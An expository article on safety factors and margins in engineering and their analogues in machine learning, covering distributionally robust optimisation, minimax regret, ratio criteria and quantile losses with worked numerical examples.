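# Safety Margins in Machine Learning: Conservative Thresholds and Objectives Beyond Average Accuracy

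## Safety factors in engineering and their translation to machine learning

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load for which its engineers design it. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can hold twice the heaviest traffic its designers expect. The extra capacity requires more steel and money, and is unused on most days. Engineers include it because their estimates of the traffic, the steel and the physics may be wrong.

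Machine learning rests on estimates too. A learning system derives its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, and its builders usually judge it by its average accuracy on further examples of the same kind. When real cases differ from those examples, the average is a poor guide to performance. Researchers have therefore looked for a reserve comparable to the bridge's. They train a system for bad conditions as well as typical ones, set its thresholds tighter than the data alone would suggest, or penalise options whose value is uncertain. Each method protects against only some errors, and each reduces accuracy or usefulness or requires more data or computation.

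### What the reserve is for

A safety factor is a ratio, and a safety margin is a difference. If a beam designed for 100 kilonewtons fails at 200, its safety factor is 2 and its safety margin is 100 kilonewtons. Structural engineers mostly use factors, while air traffic controllers use a margin, the minimum distance between two aircraft.

People have presumably always built things a little stronger than necessary, but explicit safety factors are fairly recent. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term to W. J. M. Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* of 1858, and reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Factors now differ widely between industries. The blog post *Margin in Software Systems* gives typical values of 2 for parts of buildings, 3.5 to 4 for pressure vessels and as little as 1.25 for aircraft landing gear, where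 weight must be kept low.

What does the extra strength guard against? Drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, Hansson lists five sources of failure:

1. loads higher than the designer foresaw
2. material worse than the designer foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human error, for instance in the design

Engineers can measure how loads and materials vary, and can often describe the variation with a probability distribution, but the distribution is unreliable at the extremes. Test data on a material may fit a gamma and a lognormal distribution about equally well, yet the two can differ greatly in the tails, which is where structures fail. Imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms and human error are a more serious problem, because they are mistakes in the calculation or its assumptions. It is hard to see how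 the same calculation could correct for the possibility of such mistakes.

Decision theorists distinguish *risk*, where the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, from *uncertainty*, where the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes, are unknown. Hansson argues that a safety factor deals with both, while probability calculations deal properly only with risk. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, whose analysts calculate that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. A good engineer, he says, fits the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the outcome would then be a disaster. Most people will agree, but the argument sets no limit on precautions, since the chance of a mistaken calculation would equally justify a second and third set of lifeboats.

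Some engineers would drop the safety factor altogether. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that strength and load both vary, so their ratio also varies and no single value of it means much. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure. In a lecture, Lacasse (2022), of the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, presented two cases with the same safety factor of 1.5 but very different failure probabilities. As a separate illustration, suppose load averages 100, strength averages 150, and both follow independent normal distributions. Load exceeds strength about once in 5,000 cases if each has a standard deviation of 10, and about once in 8 if each has a standard deviation of 30.

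That calculation works only because the curves are known. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, find that in most applications no objective probability of failure is available. They recommend probabilistic analysis for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, and safety factors for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. This seems right, but the critics are still correct that a factor of 1.5 carries little information unless we also know how uncertain the load and the strength were.

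### A worked rule, and whether it is rational

Building codes often split the reserve in two. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe a common version, the partial safety factor rule. The engineer begins with a pessimistic value for each quantity: the load that 95% of loads stay below (its 95% quantile), and the strength that only 5% of specimens fall short of (its 5% quantile). The engineer then multiplies the load by one factor, divides the strength by another, and accepts the design if

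$$\text{load}_{95\%} \times \gamma_{\text{load}} \;\le\; \frac{\text{strength}_{5\%}}{\gamma_{\text{strength}}}.$$

Suppose the 95th-percentile load is 100, the load factor is 1.5 and the strength factor is 1.15. The load factor raises the load to 150, so the 5th-percentile strength must be at least 150 × 1.15 = 172.5. A batch of beams with a 5th-percentile strength of 160 fails this test, even though 160 is well above the original load of 100.

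The quantiles in this rule account for measured variation. The factors applied on top of them include allowances for errors in measurement and in the model, and a "safety class" that depends on how much people will be in or around the structure. The number 1.5 therefore combines a judgement about how much engineers know with a judgement about how bad a collapse would be.

Clausen and Cantwell, two philosophers in Stockholm, ask why a rational person would use a fixed safety factor. In classical decision theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An engineer who could do this calculation would weigh the price of steel against the chance of collapse to find the right amount of extra strength. A fixed factor would then be redundant if it gave the same amount, and wrong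 otherwise.

Their answer relies on a distinction between a criterion of rightness, which defines the best choice, and a decision method, which is a procedure people can follow. They classify safety factor rules as decision methods. For example, drivers use such a rule when they stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule takes into account what is known about brakes and reaction times, as well as the wish to arrive soon, and it lets drivers keep their attention on the road. Calculating expected values while driving would be dangerous. In other settings, expected values can't be calculated, because the probabilities would have to come from unethical experiments, such as testing chemicals on people, or because nobody can measure health and money on the same scale. A person can therefore believe that the best action is the one with the highest expected value and still have good reason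 to follow a safety factor rule.

The defence depends on the numbers in the rule, and Clausen and Cantwell acknowledge how little anyone knows about them. Toxicologists commonly take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 10 to allow for the difference between species. In an invented study of rats, that dose is 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so doses below 0.4 count as safe for people. A statistical analysis of the same data puts the highest harmless human dose between about 0.15 and 33. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that all doses below 0.4 are safe, even though a factor of 10 looks cautious.

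They also mention Isaac Levi's less rigid form of decision theory, in which a person uses a set of probability functions instead of one. The person keeps the options that are best under at least one combination of probabilities and values, then picks the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Much of the work on reserves in machine learning resembles this last step, with trained models as the options.

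### Training on averages

A predictive model is a function, written $h$, that takes the features $X$ of a case, such as a patient's scan, and returns a guess at the label $Y$, such as the diagnosis. The *loss* $L$ is a number for how bad one prediction is; it might be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. In machine learning, *risk* has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is the expected loss under a given distribution of cases:

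$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)].$$

Nobody has the true distribution. Developers have $m$ training examples, and they choose the model with the lowest mean loss on those:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Empirical risk minimisation, or *average-loss training* in plainer terms, works very well when there are enough examples from the right distribution, because the mean loss on the training data is then close to the risk.

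Problems arise when a model is used on data from a different distribution than its training examples. This is called *distribution shift*, and it can happen when a model trained on one hospital's scans is used in another hospital with older machines. The developers may not know how the second hospital differs. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from missing knowledge and could in principle be removed by more information, unlike the randomness of a fair coin toss.

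Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through a further stage of training in which other averages matter. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers learn one from people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this substitution as the defining feature of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the process into two parts. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model*, a function that tends to give preferred answers higher scores. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Second, reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes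 high-scoring answers more probable.

A helpful answer can also be harmful, so *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harm judgements. An answer's *cost* measures how harmful it is, and is meant to be above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. Training raises the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. Both models are estimated from a finite number of human judgements, and either can be badly wrong about an answer unlike any that people rated.

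### From strength and load to risk

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) take their definition of safety from the engineering literature. A system is safer the lower the risk of harm and the lower the epistemic uncertainty about harm. A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity for people exceeds some threshold, such as a wrong parole decision but not a poorly compressed video. They argue that training to minimize average loss addresses the risk but not the uncertainty, and they give three reasons why this matters.

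The training examples may come from the wrong distribution, and developers may have no way to find out what the right one is. In that case, standard corrections for distribution shift do not help, because they require some knowledge of the right distribution.

Even when training data come from the right distribution, they may contain too few examples. Rare combinations of features can be missing, and for those combinations the model's output depends on untested assumptions built into its form.

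Finally, risk is a long-run average, but a deployed model handles a finite number of cases. If a diagnostic model that errs on 2% of patients is used on 20 people in a small clinic, the chance of at least one error is about 33%, and a single error puts the clinic's error rate at 5%. With so few patients, the largest error matters more than the average one. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), an earlier version of the argument, contrasts such uses with a web portal that picks news stories. The portal can learn from billions of data points and measure its average over millions of clicks, and a bad pick hurts nobody, so training on average loss is good enough.

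Engineers have several ways to deal with dangers like these. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four strategies, to each of which Varshney and Alemzadeh give a counterpart in machine learning:

| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | an airship without hydrogen | models that people can interpret, without features that have no causal link to the outcome |
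| Safety reserves | safety factors and safety margins | training against the worst of several possible conditions |
| Safe fail | a dead man's switch on a train | a model that declines to predict and hands the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | audits, training and posted warnings | software design that guides and warns the people who set up the model |

For the reserves they offer two formulas. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as how common a disease is or how many training labels are wrong. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the model's risk if the conditions turn out to be $\theta$, and let $R^*(\theta)$ be the lowest risk that any available model could have reached had the developers known $\theta$ from the start. The counterpart of a safety factor is to choose the model $h$ that achieves

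$$\min_h \max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)},$$

and the counterpart of a safety margin is to choose the one that achieves

$$\min_h \max_\theta \,\bigl[R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\bigr].$$

If the best possible model would err on 2% of cases under some condition and the actual model errs on 3%, the ratio of their error rates is 1.5 and the difference is one percentage point. Training reduces this shortfall in the condition where it is greatest, even if the average error rises. The model with the smallest worst-case ratio may not be the one with the smallest worst-case difference.

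The machine learning ratio corresponds only loosely to an engineering safety factor. A bridge designer fixes the factor in advance, and a higher factor means more reserve. The machine learning ratio measures a shortfall, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. The likeness is closer when developers set a ceiling on the ratio instead of minimising it. In an example from fairness, Varshney and Alemzadeh would limit the risk of harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. That figure is adapted from the "four-fifths rule" used in studies of discrimination, so it comes from custom, as Wöhler's factor of 2 does.

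A more serious difference is that someone has to specify the possible values of $\theta$. Engineers can often find probabilities for higher loads and worse materials, and these sources of failure have obvious counterparts in machine learning, such as a harder mix of cases and noisier labels. But the maximum in the formulas does not include failures that nobody has thought of, because no value of $\theta$ represents them.

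### Do software failures have anything to do with broken beams?

Steel and relays fail partly at random, at rates that manufacturers can measure. Software does not wear out, but a design error in a program causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that hardware safety techniques do not suit machine learning because they measure random faults in parts, whereas software failures are systematic and only a design change removes them. She is criticizing part-by-part failure analysis, but her argument would also count against safety factors if their only purpose were to absorb random variation.

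Safety factors have always covered systematic failures too. Three of the five items on Hansson's list are errors of theory, knowledge or design, which are systematic in Khlaaf's sense. Littlewood and Strigini offer a further reply in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. They accept that a program which fails on some input will fail on it again until someone repairs the fault. But nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of them will trigger a fault, so the failures that users meet are still random events, and probabilities are as appropriate for software as for hardware.

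A slightly heavier lorry strains a bridge slightly more, so a bridge that has held 200 tonnes will hold 150. Digital systems lack this continuity. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) attributes software failures to particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than to an excess of some identifiable stress. *Margin in Software Systems* therefore uses the term "margin" only where someone can quantify the maximum load and show that the system works beyond it. A web server has such a load, measured in requests per second, but an image classifier does not, because nobody can say which photograph would strain it most.

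The safety margin is best applied to the mix of cases a model faces, because its response to a single input may change abruptly but its overall risk changes smoothly with the mix. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary images and 30% of images taken in fog. If fog makes up 5% of cases, the overall error rate is 3.4%; at 10% it is 4.8%, and at 20% it is 7.6%. A developer can therefore leave room for more fog than expected. This works because the developer has identified fog as a risk and measured its effect. Extra steel in a structure helps against anything that increases the load, including causes nobody anticipated, whereas a margin for a listed set of conditions is not guaranteed to help with conditions missing from the list.

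Testing also cannot demonstrate arbitrarily low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini describe the debugging of a command and control system. At the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure; at the 130th, it was 70 times the estimate at that point, so each gain in reliability took proportionally more work to establish. Such testing cannot come close to verifying requirements of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which exist for civil aircraft. The test cases must also be statistically representative of real use, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. Statistical reserves can therefore support claims only about fairly modest levels of reliability, under conditions like those tested.

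### The pressure tank

Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, disputes the assumption that making a part more reliable makes the system safer. In her example of a pressure tank, raising the ratio of bursting pressure to working pressure, a standard safety factor, makes a rupture less likely but often adds new dangers of an explosion or a chemical reaction if the tank does rupture. A Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, *Safety*, applies the example to machine learning. A tank with thick walls bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage, so a tank with thinner walls and a relief valve may be safer. Similarly, a more accurate model errs less often, but each error still causes harm if nothing around the model catches it.

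Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, and accidents can happen even when every part is working. At a chemical plant in England, the programmers of a control computer were told that whenever a fault appeared, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all controls as they were. The computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the flow of cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. The computer did as specified, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, which a more reliable sensor or computer would not have prevented.

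The objection is sound and consistent with Varshney and Alemzadeh's scheme, in which reserves are one of four strategies. The relief valve is an example of another, safe fail, and its counterpart in machine learning is a model that passes doubtful cases to a person. Many classifiers count a case as doubtful when it lies close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that the boundary's position is a guess in regions without training data, so the model may have no evidence about a case even when it lies far from the boundary. They would always send rare combinations of features to a person.

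A pressure vessel with a relief valve still needs a safety margin. A valve that opened exactly at the bursting pressure would be useless, so designers set it to open well below that point. A threshold on a model's estimated error or harm needs the same kind of margin because the estimate may be too low.

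## Theory: minimising worst-case loss and worst-case regret

The two formulas that Varshney and Alemzadeh offer for a safety reserve take a maximum over conditions of use that the developers have to specify. Most theorists describe each condition as a probability distribution over cases, and call the collection of distributions an *uncertainty set*. *Distributionally robust optimisation*, or DRO, chooses the model whose highest risk anywhere in the set is as low as possible:

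$$\min_h \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_P(h).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set and $R_P(h)$ is the risk of model $h$ when cases come from distribution $P$. Average-loss training is the special case in which $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the distribution of the training data.

### Choosing the set and its size

Sometimes developers know which groups of cases worry them. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) mentions a single diagnostic classifier that serves several hospitals with different patients. The set then has one distribution per hospital, and training lowers the risk at the hospital where it is highest. Researchers call this method group DRO and have tried it on many image classifiers. The risk on any mixture of the hospitals' patients is also no higher than the highest hospital's risk, because it is a weighted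 average of the hospitals' risks.

Developers can also restrict which mixtures the set includes. If the developers of the classifier that struggles in fog expect fog in 5% of cases but include mixtures with up to 20% fog, they have in effect applied a safety factor of 4 to the amount of fog.

When the groups can't be specified, the usual set is a ball containing every distribution within some distance of the training distribution $P_0$. The choice of distance determines which changes the ball includes. The *f*-divergences are a family of distances that compare how probable each case is under the two distributions. In their usual form, they only allow cases that can already occur in the training data to be reweighted, so fog can become more common but can't be introduced if it was absent. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the training cases must be moved to turn one distribution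 into the other. A Wasserstein ball therefore also includes distributions with slightly altered cases that were never recorded.

The size of the ball acts as a safety factor. A wider ball contains worse distributions, and a model trained for them usually performs worse in ordinary conditions. *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (2025) describes planners who sort the possible conditions into subsets whose probabilities they know only roughly. Once the ball is large enough, it includes the distribution that puts all the probability on the subset with the worst condition, so the planners prepare for that condition as if it were certain.

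If sampling error is the only problem, statistics can be used to choose the radius of the uncertainty set. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives the example of a planner who estimates an average from $N$ independent observations without heavy tails. The true average lies within $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/N}$ of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the observations. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the radius is 0.27 for 100 observations and 0.027 for 10,000.

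There is no such formula for a move to another hospital. Kurtz and van Parys use the term "wild predictions" for the outputs of neural networks and similar models. These outputs are usually accurate, but their provable error bounds are far larger than their typical errors. A set large enough to be provably safe is then too large to be useful. In practice, the radius is chosen by judgement, like the factor of 1.5 in a building code.

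### The price of robustness

Operations researchers faced the same trade-off in planning problems. Soyster proposed in 1973 that a plan should still work if every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. Suppose a lorry carries 100 crates, each weighing between 9 and 11 kilograms. Under Soyster's rule, the lorry needs a capacity of 1,100 kilograms, even though the crates will almost never all be at their heaviest if their weights are independent.

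Smaller sets take advantage of this. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) states that with a rounded set of size $\Omega$, the plan stays within its limit with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Omega^2/2}$ if the errors are independent, bounded and symmetric. For the crates, such a set adds $\Omega \times \sqrt{100} \times 1 = 10\,\Omega$ kilograms to the expected load. With $\Omega = 3$, the lorry needs a capacity of 1,030 kilograms, and the chance of overloading it is at most 1.1%.

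*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) uses a set that is easier to explain. Its "budget of uncertainty" $\Gamma$ is the number of quantities that may take their worst values at the same time, while the rest stay at their expected values. A budget of zero ignores uncertainty, and a budget equal to the number of quantities gives Soyster's plan. In the paper's test problem, a planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items under a weight limit of 4,000, when each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than listed.

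| Budget Γ | Value of the load | Value given up | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | none | about one half |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% | at most 0.57% |
| 82 | 5,408 | 3.3% | at most 5 in a billion |
| 200 (Soyster) | 5,283 | 5.5% | zero |

Giving up 1.5% of the value removes nearly all the danger, and giving up the other 4% guards against coincidences that hardly ever happen. Such a small sacrifice is enough only if the errors are independent. If a faulty scale lists every item 9% too light, all the errors occur together and only Soyster's plan still works. Hansson's list of what safety factors guard against includes errors of theory and design, which are correlated in the same way. So are the errors caused by many distribution shifts; an old scanner, for example, degrades every image it takes.

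### Noise and regret

DRO minimises the maximum total risk across distributions, and part of that risk may be noise that no model can remove. Zhang and colleagues point out that one very noisy distribution can then dominate the maximum, so that training neglects the others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the problem with two models that each predict a single number and are scored by squared error.

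Under the distribution $P_1$, the outcome is always 0.1. Under $P_2$, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Model 1 always predicts 0.3 and Model 2 always predicts 0.6. The risk of Model 1 is $(0.3-0.1)^2 = 0.04$ under $P_1$ and $\tfrac12(0.3)^2 + \tfrac12(0.7)^2 = 0.29$ under $P_2$. The risk of Model 2 is 0.25 under $P_1$ and 0.26 under $P_2$.

| | Risk under $P_1$ | Risk under $P_2$ | Worst risk | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
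|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 6.25 |

DRO picks Model 2 because its worst-case risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the other model. This choice lowers the risk by 0.03 if the coin is the true source and raises it by 0.21 otherwise. Almost all the risk under $P_2$ is unavoidable, since even the ideal guess of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25.

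A model's *regret* under a distribution is its risk minus the lowest risk that any available model could reach there, so it excludes the risk that none of them could avoid. Varshney and Alemzadeh make the same subtraction in their counterpart of a safety margin. Minimax regret optimisation chooses the model whose worst regret is lowest. Kurtz and van Parys trace the idea to Savage, who suggested it in 1951 because the worst-case rule that Wald had advocated in 1945 seemed too conservative.

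The lowest available risk is 0.04 under $P_1$ and 0.26 under $P_2$. Model 1 therefore has regrets of 0 and 0.03, and Model 2 has regrets of 0.21 and 0, so minimising worst-case regret means choosing Model 1. One might prefer that choice because the true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, and Model 1 misses each by 0.2, while Model 2 misses them by 0.5 and 0.1.

*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds for squared loss in general. The risk is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome, plus noise. Regret subtracts the risk of the best available model, so the noise cancels. Minimising worst-case regret therefore means minimising the largest difference between the model's squared distance from the true average and that of the best available model.

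Regret can also mislead. Agarwal and Zhang give a second set of risks, here with 0.01 for a quantity that they only require to be small:

| | Risk under $P_1$ | Risk under $P_2$ | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The regret criterion narrowly selects Model B, while DRO selects Model C. DRO arguably makes the better choice, since Model C is worse than B by only 0.01 under $P_1$ and better by 0.50 under $P_2$. The problem with the regret criterion here is that it measures the other two models' regret under $P_1$ against Model A, which is perfect under $P_1$ but so bad under $P_2$ that nobody would use it. Agarwal and Zhang expect this problem when the best model differs greatly from one distribution to the next, possibly because the best models overfit.

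The choice between the criteria therefore depends on why some distributions have higher risk. If the reason is noise, worst-case regret is the better criterion. Worst-case total risk is safer if the low risks come from specialised models that fail elsewhere, because those risks are then a poor benchmark.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

Varshney and Alemzadeh's counterpart of a safety factor is a model's risk divided by the lowest available risk. In the coin example, minimising the worst-case ratio selects Model 1, as minimising worst-case regret does, because the worst ratio is 0.29/0.26 = 1.12 for Model 1 and 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 for Model 2. *Relative Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2013) credits Kouvelis and Yu with the terms "absolute robust" for decisions that minimise the worst value, "robust deviation" for those that minimise the worst regret, and "relative robust" for those that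 minimise the worst relative regret.

A ratio has no units, which is useful when stakes vary widely. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) compares the three criteria for auctions and similar markets. As the possible values of the goods approach zero, so does the guaranteed absolute performance, and as the values grow, the worst-case regret grows without limit. Only the ratio gives a useful guarantee over the whole range.

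But a ratio depends on where zero is set. In an auction, zero naturally means that nothing is sold, while the zero of a loss function is often a convention. If we add 1 to every loss in the coin example, the regrets stay the same but the worst ratios fall to 1.02 and 1.20.

The ratio is even less reliable as a criterion when the best attainable risk is zero or close to it. In the example with three models, the lowest risk under $P_1$ is 0, so Models B and C have infinite ratios there and would have them even if their risks were tiny. If we count Model A's 0/0 as 1, its worst ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the criterion selects Model A, the only one of the three that nobody would use. When the best risk is slightly above zero, the ratio is defined but hard to measure. If the best model makes one error in 1,000 test cases, one more error by that model halves every ratio that has its risk as the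 denominator. Kurtz and van Parys likewise prefer an absolute guarantee when the best attainable cost may be zero, and a relative one when that cost grows with the size of the set.

### How much data a guarantee needs

Developers usually have training examples from $P_0$ alone. Agarwal and Zhang imitate the other distributions by reweighting these examples, so that a foggy image counts four times if fog is four times as common in the target distribution. Let $B$ be the largest weight that any case receives under any distribution in the set. With $n$ examples and a bounded, reasonably smooth loss, their method trains a model $\hat h$ that satisfies, with high probability,

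$$\max_{P} \text{Regret}_P(\hat h) \;\le\; \min_h \max_P \text{Regret}_P(h) + O\!\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The last term accounts for the finite sample, and the $O$ hides constants and the complexity of the models and the set. If fog makes up 5% of the training data and up to 20% of the target, $B$ is 4. Taken literally, the bound then requires 16 times as many examples as it would without shift.

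The full theorem requires less data because its main term depends on the average squared weight, not the largest weight. In the fog example that average is about 1.5, so about 1.5 times as many examples would be enough. For a target that consists entirely of fog, both $B$ and the average squared weight are 20. Needing twenty times the data is roughly what we would expect, since only one training image in twenty shows fog. If no training image shows fog, $B$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

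More data also cannot reduce the first term on the right, the lowest worst-case regret any model could reach. For Models A, B and C, this term is 0.50.

Regret does have a statistical advantage. For squared loss and a convex class of models, Agarwal and Zhang improve the allowance to order $B/n$. They also construct a case that meets the same conditions in which the worst risk under DRO approaches its best value no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, because differences between two models' losses vary less from sample to sample than the losses themselves. (When the cap $B$ is the only restriction on the weights, the worst risk equals the average loss over the worst $1/B$ of cases, known as CVaR.)

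Calculating regret takes extra computing time because it requires finding the lowest attainable risk for every distribution in the set. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm fits a model to each distribution and then refits a shared model about $n^2$ times to reweighted data. Zhang and colleagues replace the refits with small update steps and estimate each group's lowest risk while they train the shared model. This is much faster but still requires training one extra model per group. Hastings and colleagues use a different objective that has the same solution for squared loss, and avoid much of the extra computation when the model is a neural network.

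### Does low regret leave anything in reserve?

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) compares the methods on a textbook problem. A newspaper seller pays 0.1 for each paper, sells it for 2, and must order before knowing the demand. Demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of radius 10.

| Method | Papers ordered | Lowest expected profit in the set | Worst regret |
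|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

A seller using DRO orders fewer papers to guard against low demand. One using the regret criterion orders more, because an unsold paper costs little and a missed sale costs a lot. The extra stock is a kind of reserve, but it protects against missed sales when demand is high and slightly lowers profit when demand is low.

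In some problems, minimising worst-case regret adds no safety margin. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, for losses that are strictly convex quadratic functions of the decision and the uncertain quantity, the decision that minimises average loss also minimises worst-case regret, whatever the radius. Shifts in opposite directions cause equal regret, so adjusting the decision to guard against one would increase the regret from the other.

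Kurtz and van Parys studied a company that places a hub among its customers, where the cost of serving each customer is the squared distance to the hub. In their example, the location that minimised worst-case regret had a higher worst-case cost than the location chosen by trusting the predicted distribution of customers, at every size of prediction error. They conclude that minimising regret is too optimistic, because it gives up protection in bad conditions to do well in good ones.

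Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the right response should depend on the payoffs. When papers are expensive, the regret criterion makes the seller more cautious as uncertainty grows. This is a fair defence of regret as a way to make good decisions, but it also implies that the criterion does not reliably make decisions cautious.

Linear regression shows the benefit of minimising worst-case regret most clearly. It falls outside the quadratic result because the model multiplies the uncertain features by the coefficients it has to choose. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) proves that average-loss training can then have unlimited regret after a small shift. Training may give a huge coefficient to a feature that hardly varies in the observed data, and that coefficient causes large errors once the feature starts to vary.

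Minimax regret keeps the worst regret within a constant multiple of $\kappa\varepsilon^2$, the best rate any method can achieve, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the ball and $\kappa$ measures how sensitive the problem is to small shifts. DRO matches this rate when the model predicts only a few outputs. With many outputs, its worst regret can be larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features or outputs, whichever is smaller. Ordinary regression with a suitable penalty on large coefficients also attains the best rate, so this protection need not require heavy computation.

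All these results measure how far a model is from the best attainable one, without setting a limit on harm. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of at most 5%. Images from its old scanners are so poor that even the best possible model errs on 8% of patients. A model that matches it has zero regret and a ratio of 1, the best possible, but exceeds the hospital's limit. On the new scanners, the best possible model errs on 0.5% of patients, so a model that errs on 3% has a ratio of 6 but is within the limit.

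Varshney and Alemzadeh define harm by a severity threshold, but their two formulas contain no threshold. Engineers compare a bridge's strength with its load, not with the strongest bridge that could have been built from the same steel.

DRO comes closer to the engineer's reserve, because the highest risk in the set is an upper bound on the risk under every distribution in it. If that bound is 4% and the limit is 5%, the margin is one percentage point, less an allowance for error in estimating the 4%. But minimising the bound does not guarantee that it falls below the limit. With the old scanners in the set, it cannot fall below 8%, so the hospital has to stop using the model on images from those scanners or find another way to reduce the errors.

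Another method, which Kurtz and van Parys attribute to Long and colleagues, begins with the acceptable level. In *satisficing*, a planner names a target cost $f_0$ and looks for the decision whose cost rises most slowly as the prediction gets worse:

$$\text{cost} \;\le\; f_0 + \alpha \times (\text{size of the prediction error}),$$

with $\alpha$ as small as possible. If the target is 4, the limit is 10 and $\alpha$ is 2, the prediction can be wrong by 3 units before the cost can reach the limit. That is spare capacity in the engineer's sense, and the planner pays for it by accepting a target above the lowest cost attainable under the predicted conditions. Kurtz and van Parys set the target 4% higher in their hub example.

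They also prove that, under common convexity conditions, some satisficing decision is identical to a worst-case decision for an uncertainty set of some radius. Satisficing may therefore produce no new designs, but the planner can choose a tolerable cost and derive the radius from it, which is easier than guessing how far conditions might shift.

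## Theory: minimising quantiles and tail averages of loss

DRO and minimax regret require developers to describe how the distribution of cases might change. Another kind of safety margin starts from a single distribution, usually that of the training data, and gives extra weight to the cases where the model does worst. The main choice is how large a share of bad cases to protect against.

Suppose we compare two models on ten equally likely cases. Model A has a loss of 1 in nine cases and 11 in the tenth, and Model B has a loss of 2.5 in all ten. The mean loss is 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B, so average-loss training selects A. That choice is sensible if a loss of 11 means an eleven-minute delay, but much less so if it means an injury.

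### Quantiles and tail averages

The *quantile loss level* is the loss that a stated share of cases do not exceed. If $\alpha$ is the tail fraction, the share of worst cases left over, the level is

$$q_\alpha = \min\{t : P(L \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

Banks know it as value-at-risk, or VaR, and commonly use shares of 90%, 95% or 99%. At 90% it is 1 for Model A and 2.5 for Model B, so it favours A even more strongly than the mean does. It would still be 1 if A's worst loss were 1,000 instead of 11, because a quantile ignores how bad the cases beyond it are. (Quantile risk minimisation, which takes a quantile of the risks in different domains, has the same limitation.)

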